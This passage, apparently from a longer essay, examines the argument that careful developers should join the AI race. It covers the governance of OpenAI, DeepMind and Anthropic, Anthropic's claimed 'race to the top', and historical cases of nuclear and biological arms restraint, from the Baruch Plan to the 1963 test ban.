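The agreement covered a technology that didn't exist yet, and in the meantime Google's control grew through ordinary business decisions. In 2018 Google moved DeepMind's hospital app into a new health division, and the independent panel that Suleyman had set up to scrutinise DeepMind's health work was disbanded. DeepMind also tried to negotiate a more independent legal structure. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks had failed and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to a Wall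 Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

### OpenAI's nonprofit

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." This was the responsible-developer argument, with Google as the worse actor. Musk's grievance was more personal. Fortune (2026) reports that he testified in 2026 that OpenAI began after Google's co-founder Larry Page insulted him by calling him a "specieist", apparently meaning that he was prejudiced in favour of humans over machines.

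Altman proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, should govern the project, and that researchers' pay shouldn't depend on what they built, according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*. OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its 2018 charter went further than anything DeepMind had agreed with Google. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI doesn't seem to have ever acted on this promise, and it has always been free to decide that no rival qualifies.

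The nonprofit's difficulties began with money. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. In emails quoted by Fortune (2024), Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". The founders were soon discussing a for-profit arm. According to OpenAI's lawyers, Musk wanted one too, tried to control it, and left when he couldn't (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Brockman also had mixed motives. In 2017 he asked in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, with a limit on investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

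The nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary, and in November 2023 it fired Altman. Former directors later testified that they had objected to his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Many of them were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but the staff and Microsoft could have rebuilt the company without it. The directors hadn't accused Altman of releasing a dangerous model, so the episode doesn't show that staff would have sided with him if they had.

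In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It backed down the following May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who did more to preserve that control than the nonprofit's own board had in 2023. The restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025 turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. It also removed the limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

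Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The jury never considered whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to the nonprofit's mission, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal.

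### Anthropic's trust and its shareholders

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research until the end of 2020. He and six others founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jaan Tallinn, who had backed DeepMind, led its first funding round. Amodei has denied that they left OpenAI because of Microsoft's investment in it. He has said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

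Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start, but its founders thought that wasn't enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law lets directors of such a company consider the public interest, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. So in 2023 Anthropic gave a special class of stock to a trust whose five trustees had no financial interest in the company. The trustees would choose a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority.

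Anthropic called the trust an experiment and allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change or undo it without the trustees' consent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes this as a "failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees. The required majority rises over time, so the trust should become harder to weaken as AI becomes more powerful.

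The trust could choose most of the board, but a vacancy left it without a majority. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven seats in October, four of which the trust could fill. One of those four had been empty since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, with Amodei entitled to break a tie.

In November 2026, Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each for its stock market listing. The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026).

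| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| The trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| The seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| Holders of ordinary shares | The other 49.9% |
| Other employees | Votes on a few matters, through a separate class of stock |
| Google and Amazon | Almost no votes, though they own nearly 10% and 11% of the company |

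An impatient investor can't take over a company built like this. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic also warns shareholders it may delay or give up opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. But the structure does less to protect the public from the founders. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly and would have to act through the directors it chooses. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), concludes from the share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's staff could help defeat their board by voting, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did.

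The founders' special votes eventually lapse. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if the group that holds those votes has fewer than three founders for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears. The trust would then matter far more. Its first trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. Newer ones include former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. There is no public sign that the trust has overruled Anthropic's management, so nobody knows how it would fare in a crisis like OpenAI's.

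### More founders, more developers

Musk registered another AI company, xAI, in March 2023. Later that month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He said he wanted a "truth-seeking" alternative to OpenAI. xAI started as a benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, less than three months after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, founded Safe Superintelligence. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

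Distrust of Google and then of OpenAI had by now helped to produce four new developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, more teams usually mean more danger. Some of these people would surely have worked on advanced AI anyway, perhaps speeding up Google or OpenAI, so the four companies added less speed than four entirely new teams would have. But funding grew enormously. Musk's $1 billion was meant to impress people in 2015, and in March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round.

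The founders' distrust of one another didn't prevent financial ties between their companies. Altman started OpenAI so that Google wouldn't be the first to develop advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company. Google now owns nearly a tenth of Anthropic.

### How the race to the top is supposed to work

If a responsible company only added to the competition, premise 5 would be false. Amodei argues that Anthropic also starts a "race to the top", meaning that it shows other companies what careful development looks like and gives them reasons to imitate it. He denies that the phrase means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

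The simplest way for a responsible developer to influence its rivals is to publish safety methods they can use. It can also influence them through recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes apply similar pressure. Detailed public reports on a model's risks also help outsiders judge the whole industry.

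The recruitment story is plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way or the companies that adopted it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show Anthropic that they would fit in. That would mislead the companies they rejected about what recruits want.

Customers can lower developers' standards as well as raise them. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic for insisting on two limits and signed contracts with rivals that didn't insist on them. Publishing safety research can also speed up the race. In 2017 Amodei and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI from people's judgements of its behaviour. They saw it as safety research, and it made models better at doing what people wanted. It also helped make ChatGPT possible, which sped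 up the race more than any other product has.

Amodei admits this tension in his strategy. He writes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

### What rivals copied

AI companies copy one another constantly, and they copy products as readily as precautions.

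| What spread | Who went first | Who followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots for the public | OpenAI, November 2022 | Google and Anthropic, March 2023 |
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
| Models that reason at length before answering | OpenAI, September 2024 | Google, December 2024; Anthropic, February 2025 |
| Coding agents that work from the command line | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025; Google, June 2025 |
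| A promise to admit embedded evaluators | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, the same day |

The safety frameworks are the best evidence for the race to the top. Anthropic published the first, and its two main competitors published similar documents within eight months. But the nonprofit now called METR had developed the idea, and the British government had asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI might have written a framework that winter even without Anthropic's example. The three companies also made similar exceptions for cases where rivals are careless, which suggests that companies can copy loopholes too.

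The promise to admit embedded evaluators spread faster than anything else in the table. But according to Mowshowitz, the companies aren't providing the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

Anthropic can also raise its rivals' standards by supporting laws that bind them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose more about safety. He also writes that Anthropic's peers have adopted positions it had held for years. He isn't a neutral judge of this, and some of them may have changed their positions because they noticed that AI had become more dangerous. But laws apply whether or not rivals admire Anthropic, and they also cover companies that take little interest in safety.

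### What rivals hurried

A company can speed up a race without releasing anything, as the release of ChatGPT shows. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but decided to use it for safety research and not to sell it yet. That autumn, according to a 2023 report in the Atlantic, OpenAI's staff heard a rumour that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and OpenAI's leaders hurried to release their own, ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November.

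Google's managers responded by declaring a "code red". The company announced its own chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks, and in April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Hassabis ran the combined group in "strike teams", a method from his work making video games, and moved researchers onto shared code with definite goals. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) credits this with helping Google's Gemini models overtake OpenAI's on benchmarks within two and a half years. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* notes that OpenAI then declared its own "code red".

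Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot, Claude, in 2022, probably at some commercial cost. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, co-wrote a paper that praised the delay and contrasted it with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have prompted at other companies. Altman complained to her about the paper, and within six weeks she had voted to fire him and lost her own seat. OpenAI's leaders clearly knew about Anthropic's delay, but there is little sign that it slowed them down.

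Anthropic also became less reluctant to lead. In March 2023 it said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. A year later it released Claude 3, which it advertised as outperforming its rivals' models. It released a coding agent, Claude Code, in 2025, and competitors had similar tools within four months. Coding agents matter more than most products because AI companies use them to build their next models. Other companies were also working on coding agents, so Anthropic may have made them available only a few months sooner.

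By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus described a business plan built around "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. The company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Companies tend to exaggerate business risks in prospectuses so that investors can't complain later. Still, Amodei wants the law to limit how fast this same process can go.

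### Whether the top is high enough

Mowshowitz objects that the race to the top could work exactly as Amodei describes and still do more harm than good. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one to build superintelligence and one to match Anthropic's precautions. He considers those precautions "woefully inadequate", so rivals who adopted all of them would still be too reckless, and would reach superintelligence sooner. And since Amodei accepts that a company can raise its rivals' standards from second place, Mowshowitz sees less reason for Anthropic to lead.

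Amodei answers that the right choices can make the risks very small, in which case copying a careful company is very valuable. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Neither can settle the matter by pointing to today's models, because they disagree mainly about systems that don't exist yet.

Another problem is that the two races don't influence the same developers. A company imitates Anthropic's precautions if it wants the same recruits and customers or fears the same journalists. OpenAI and Google have these incentives, and in the Future of Life Institute's index they scored close to Anthropic and well above the other companies. We would expect this if the race to the top worked, although OpenAI and DeepMind were both doing safety research before Anthropic existed. A foreign government or a company that doesn't care about its reputation is less likely to imitate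 the precautions, but it can still copy a new product or train on a leading model's outputs. The worse actor in premise 1 may therefore get most of the acceleration but adopt few of the precautions.

### Why nobody has the balance

A small influence on a rival could decide whether a careful developer should join the race. In the first section's worked example, the risk of disaster was 20 per cent when the rival worked alone and 21 per cent when the careful developer joined and both hurried. If the hurrying rival followed the careful developer's example enough to cut its own risk from 30 to 27 per cent, the overall risk would fall to 19.5 per cent. Joining would then be the right decision, because the risk would be lower than if the rival worked alone.

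Premise 5 is still false in that case, because the rival is more dangerous than it would have been alone. For the premise to be true, the careful developer's example would have to cut the rival's risk by more than a third, to below 20 per cent. The careful developer can do some good without meeting that standard, since it might win. But a change of three percentage points in a rival's risk is far too small for anyone to detect.

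To compare the two effects, researchers would need to know how many months earlier rivals reached each level of capability because of Anthropic, and how much safer Anthropic's influence made those rivals' models. They would then need to estimate how much danger each lost month adds, so that they could measure both effects in the same units. They would also have to guess what Anthropic's staff and investors would have done otherwise. For example, an engineer who would otherwise have worked at OpenAI speeds up the industry less by working at Anthropic than one who would have become a doctor.

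Nobody seems to have measured how a company like Anthropic changes the rest of the AI industry. There is no similar industry without Anthropic to compare it with. Companies respond to the same advances, laws and summits at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether one copied another. The feared disasters haven't happened, so researchers can't count them. The best evidence about why a company released a model or adopted a safeguard is in its private messages.

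Those messages sometimes become public. Musk's lawsuit failed, but it put hundreds of pages of emails, texts and diary entries into evidence, so historians can now see how far fear of Google shaped OpenAI. Similar records of later release decisions would show whether managers mentioned a competitor's product or its safety practices, and how often each led them to change the release date. Anthropic could start by publishing, without names, how many recruits cited each safety practice as a reason for joining and what the companies they turned down did next.

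## When hostile states have held back, and when they have not

A careful developer doesn't need to beat a worse one if both can agree not to build the technology. Premise 6 of the responsible-developer argument is that no such agreement is available. The premise looks most plausible for hostile states, because no higher authority can punish them for cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on controlling the atomic bomb and never discussed giving up the hydrogen bomb. They agreed to ban biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly built more. However, in 1963 they agreed to stop testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere, and both stopped.

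### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The offer began as a report that Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote for the State Department. They thought inspectors alone couldn't stop a country from using its nuclear power industry to make bombs. So they proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a weapon. It would spread these plants across several countries, so no country would have them all if the system collapsed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that nobody proposed anything so radical for other weapons in the 1940s.

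President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. On 14 June he told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as the Carnegie Endowment recounts. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed taking the steps in nearly the opposite order.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
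| First step | Survey uranium and other resources, including those of the Soviet Union | Ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months |
| When the United States would give up its bombs | At the end | At the beginning |
| Who would check | An agency that managed the most dangerous plants itself | A committee under the UN Security Council |
| Who would punish cheats | The United Nations, with no country able to veto it | Each country, under its own laws |

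Each side's plan would have required the other to take the first big risk. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained about this to Truman. He wrote that the Soviets had only two advantages in the negotiations, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted them to give up both before he decided whether to keep negotiating.

The Soviets had other reasons for distrust. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, and inspectors would have revealed the locations of Soviet plants, making them easier to attack. Some American generals openly favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. The Americans relied on the bomb to make up for their smaller army in Europe, and thought that without inspectors only they would obey a ban. The American ambassador in Moscow called Gromyko's plan "thoroughly disingenuous"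 in a telegram, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946).

Baruch spent much of his effort trying to abolish the veto, though the veto hardly mattered. If a country had started building bombs in secret, the others could have threatened war whether or not it vetoed a resolution.

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In November 1946 he let his foreign minister add international inspection to the Soviet proposals, just after a Soviet adviser had warned that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose any checking at all. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, doesn't take the change as a sign that Stalin wanted an agreement. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland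 abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council ended the plan.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that more competent diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, and anything less would have left the Americans unsure whether the Soviets were complying. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a less expansionist Soviet Union or two sides with roughly equal forces. They also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

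The Baruch Plan gives premise 6 only limited support. It was one of the most demanding arms agreements ever proposed, and by the middle of 1946 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was really trying to reach an agreement. A history on the US Energy Department's OSTI website calls the UN talks a debate "in name only". Their failure doesn't show whether rivals who wanted a more modest agreement could have reached one.

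### The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 shocked the US government, and several physicists and officials wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb. This weapon uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion in forms of hydrogen. Designers can make it more powerful by adding fuel, so its explosive power has no natural limit.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers what to do. Eight of the nine met in October under Oppenheimer's chairmanship. The General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended more work on atomic bombs, including some for the battlefield. All eight opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, though they gave it a better than even chance of working within five years.

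Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to develop it. They feared it might become "a weapon of genocide" and hoped that American restraint would set an example. They argued that if the Soviets built one anyway, an American one wouldn't deter them any better than the large American stock of atomic bombs.

The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they were more willing than the others to bargain over it. They wanted Truman to invite other countries to join the United States in a pledge not to develop it. Baruch's plan had failed over inspection, but they thought this pledge could work without inspectors. Nobody could be confident that a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test from far away, as the Americans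 had just detected the Soviet atomic test.

### Truman's decision

The five atomic energy commissioners split three to two in favour of holding back. Truman then asked three people to advise him: David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission and opposed the bomb; Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, who wanted it; and Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State. Acheson couldn't see why Stalin would follow an American example. The heads of the armed forces told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb.

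On 31 January 1950, the three advisers took Truman their recommendation to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. McGeorge Bundy, in The New York Review of Books (1982), reports that the meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice.

In 1950 Truman announced that work on "the so-called hydrogen or superbomb" would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control, according to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*. In March he secretly ordered an all-out programme.

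Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thinks Truman made the right choice between the options his advisers gave him, but they had left one out. The United States could have proposed to the Soviet Union that neither country test a hydrogen bomb, which was close to what Fermi and Rabi had suggested. Both countries could have continued their theoretical work. Bundy found no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate. The debate was secret, so nobody outside the government could argue for the idea. He thinks the two camps inside the government disliked each other too much to look for a compromise.

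A ban on testing the hydrogen bomb also had to come before the first test. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military science during the war, saw this in early 1952 and pressed Secretary of State Dean Acheson to act, but by then the programme had too much support to stop.

Truman's government assumed that premise 6 was true when it built the hydrogen bomb, and didn't try to check. It never asked Stalin whether he would accept a ban, though Bundy doesn't claim that he would have.

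In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which he was charged, among other things, with opposing the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned hardest for the bomb, testified that he would trust the country's vital interests more in other hands, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011) recounts. Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing, called the hydrogen bomb charge irrelevant. But he also wrote that the government's advisers should be convinced that it needed "the strongest possible offensive capabilities", a standard that would have ruled out almost anyone who recommended restraint.

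Besides the bomb, the case against Oppenheimer concerned a lie he had once told a security officer about an incident that might have involved spying. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought an unknown person would certainly have lost his clearance for that. Oppenheimer told the hearing that the 1949 report would have had a different tone if its authors had known what they knew by early 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had worked out how to make the bomb. So his objection had depended partly on the weapon looking hard to build.

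### How much would waiting have cost?

The United States tested each kind of bomb first.

| Kind of bomb | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| Atomic bomb with some fusion fuel | May 1951 | August 1953, about 400 kilotons |
| True hydrogen bomb | November 1952, 10 megatons, far too heavy for a practical weapon | November 1955, about 1.6 megatons, dropped from an aircraft |
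| True hydrogen bomb in a form that aircraft could carry | March 1954, 15 megatons | The same test of November 1955 |

*Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) puts the gap between comparable American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests at three years. People who defend Truman's decision often say the Soviets were only ten months behind, counting from November 1952 to August 1953, but the Soviet bomb of 1953 was a different and more limited design.

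Herbert York was the first director of the laboratory at Livermore, California, which the government set up in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos on the hydrogen bomb. He later campaigned to end nuclear testing. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), York worked out what would probably have happened if Truman had taken Oppenheimer's advice and Stalin had pursued the bomb anyway.

York assumed that the Americans would have kept improving their atomic bombs. In November 1952 they tested a 500-kiloton bomb that used no fusion, and they could have tested it sooner if they hadn't been waiting for the hydrogen bomb to be ready. The Soviet test of August 1953 would therefore only have brought the Soviets level. The Americans would have detected it, realised that fusion was involved, and started a crash programme of their own. If that programme had moved at the pace of the real one, they would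 have had a hydrogen bomb by April 1956. York thought they could have had it as early as September 1955, because they would have had better computers and several more years of related research.

The Soviet date is harder to estimate because the American test of 1952 showed Soviet scientists that a much more powerful design was possible, and its fallout may have given them clues about how it worked. York thought they would probably have taken some years longer without this help. In his worst plausible case, they would have finished just as soon without it.

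| | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the United States would have finished somewhere between two months ahead and five months behind. York thought this would hardly have mattered. A country usually needs several years to get from a first test to a large arsenal, and the Americans could produce weapons faster. They also had far more to retaliate with, about 3,000 nuclear weapons in 1955 compared with about 200 for the Soviets. He called the usual belief that restraint would have led to disaster "almost surely wrong".

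The possible benefit was a delay until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, since both were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been. York thought the chance that they would agree to do without hydrogen bombs was much less than even, but worth a small risk.

York's dates are less certain than they look because they depend on when somebody would have thought of Teller and Ulam's design, which uses radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, called Teller's discovery "largely accidental". If he was right, the Americans might have taken much longer in York's alternative worlds, and the Soviets might have had the idea first. Teller himself called it "a relatively slight modification" of ideas from 1946. If Teller was right, the Soviets might not have needed help from the American test, and York's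 worst case becomes more likely.

It is unclear whether the Soviets had help. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the fallout may well have revealed the essential secret, and that the British learned it from debris of the 1955 Soviet test. Soviet scientists later said they had bungled their analysis of the fallout. Gorelik (2020), in *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, thinks that Andrei Sakharov, the leading Soviet designer, invented the design independently.

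Even if York is wrong by a year or so, the Soviets would still have needed to turn one successful test into an arsenal while the Americans held thousands of atomic bombs. Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought that a president who had chosen not to build the hydrogen bomb, and then had to announce that the Soviets had one, would have been in desperate political trouble. Bundy was probably right about the risk to Truman, but York was asking whether the country could have survived holding back.

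### What Stalin would have done

Oppenheimer's majority hoped that the Soviets might follow an American example, but Sakharov thought this hope was mistaken. He wrote in 1989 that Stalin and his circle already knew what the hydrogen bomb could do and would never have given it up. He thought they would have seen American restraint either as "a cunning, deceptive, distracting maneuver" or as stupidity or weakness, and would have exploited it while continuing their own work. Sakharov was by then a dissident who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, and he was not trying to please the Pentagon. Gorelik agrees with him, and Holloway also doubts that Stalin would have reciprocated.

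The timing of the Soviet programme supports them. Soviet physicists had been studying a hydrogen bomb since 1946. The government expanded the work in June 1948 and recruited Sakharov, more than a year and a half before Truman's decision. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* attributes the expansion to a report on the American work from the spy Klaus Fuchs. The report was so detailed that Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American effort, when the Americans were actually giving the hydrogen bomb a low priority. Stalin's government sped up because it overestimated its rival, much as Americans later did over the missile gap.

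This makes it hard to believe that quiet American restraint would have impressed Stalin. A public pledge might have had a slightly better chance, because tests could be detected and Stalin would have been giving up a weapon that neither side had. Sakharov dismissed that idea too, though he was 28 in January 1950 and had no inside knowledge of Stalin's thinking.

But Sakharov's reply doesn't undermine York's main conclusion, because York had already assumed that Stalin would go ahead. An agreement was probably unavailable in 1950, as premise 6 requires, but the United States could still have waited safely. The responsible-developer argument leaves out this possibility. A government can hold back for a time without any agreement if it can see its rival's progress and can catch up before the rival gains much from its lead.

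Stalin died in March 1953, before the Soviets had tested any bomb that used fusion. A year later his successor as premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a new world war would mean "the end of world civilization" (Holloway, *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*). York's hope for a delay therefore wasn't foolish. However, Malenkov spoke less than two weeks after the largest American test. If nobody had tested a hydrogen bomb, the leaders of the mid-1950s might have been less frightened of war.

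### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same, the kind of step Truman had refused to take in 1950. The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War and had made them from anthrax and several other diseases. By 1973 it had destroyed its stockpile, and it kept only defensive research, such as work on vaccines.

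Nixon renounced biological weapons because his officials had reviewed them and found little use for them, not because he was soft on the Soviet Union. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and a change in the wind can carry them to the wrong army. They are also cheap, so American research might teach poorer countries how to threaten the United States. And Nixon already had nuclear weapons, a much more reliable way to retaliate. "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em," he told his speechwriter William Safire.

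The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it set up no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. In 1974 it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation whose institutes made vaccines and other medical products while secretly working on weapons. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on plague, smallpox and anthrax. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir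 Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

There is little evidence that American restraint led the Soviets to cheat more than they otherwise would have. Leading Soviet biologists wanted money for genetic engineering and persuaded the leadership that it had military uses. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and had assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. The United States may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reports that the FBI used double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false hints of a secret American programme.

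So the convention completely failed to stop the Soviet programme. Nixon's decision was still right for the United States, because the weapons were worth so little to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Soviet germ arsenal reduces American security by 2 points. An American arsenal might win back 0.2 of a point by deterring an attack slightly better than nuclear weapons do, but it might also lose 0.5 through accidents, expense and the knowledge it spreads to other countries. The United States is then 0.3 better off without the arsenal even if the Soviets cheat, so it isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. The Pentagon had largely agreed with this reasoning.

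Nuclear weapons can't deter an attack that nobody can trace. This is a real worry with diseases, and the best objection to relying on nuclear deterrence, but an American stock of anthrax couldn't have been aimed at an unknown attacker either. Vaccines and early detection would have helped, and the convention allowed both. The convention's lack of inspections was a more serious problem, because it made a huge Soviet programme easier to overlook.

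Inspections would have been difficult in any case, because the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons. Governments spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors wouldn't catch cheats and might learn military and commercial secrets, a worry about intrusion similar to the Soviets' in 1946.

### Agreements that rivals could check

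The test ban that nobody proposed to Truman became a treaty under Kennedy, though by then both sides had hydrogen bombs. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had first informally paused testing in late 1958. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviets suddenly resumed in September 1961. Negotiations for a permanent ban on all tests then stalled over inspections. Instruments couldn't always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspections on Soviet territory. They asked for at least seven a year, and Khrushchev offered two or three.

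In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. Each side could detect explosions in the banned places from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. None of the three countries has openly tested a bomb in those places since, although some underground tests have leaked radioactive material across borders.

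The 1963 treaty has lasted partly because it required so little. Both superpowers went on developing new warheads through underground tests, and carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but barely slowed the arms race. The 1996 treaty banning all tests would do more but still isn't in force. Arms Control Wonk points out that 44 named countries have to ratify it, whereas the 1963 treaty needed only three.

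The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required its members to give up much more. The United States, Britain and Japan had all planned large new fleets of battleships after the First World War. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American ships, including 15 under construction, and then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped. The treaty limited the total size of the three battle fleets in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and largely stopped the building of battleships for ten years. Japan accepted the smaller share partly because the Americans and British agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific.

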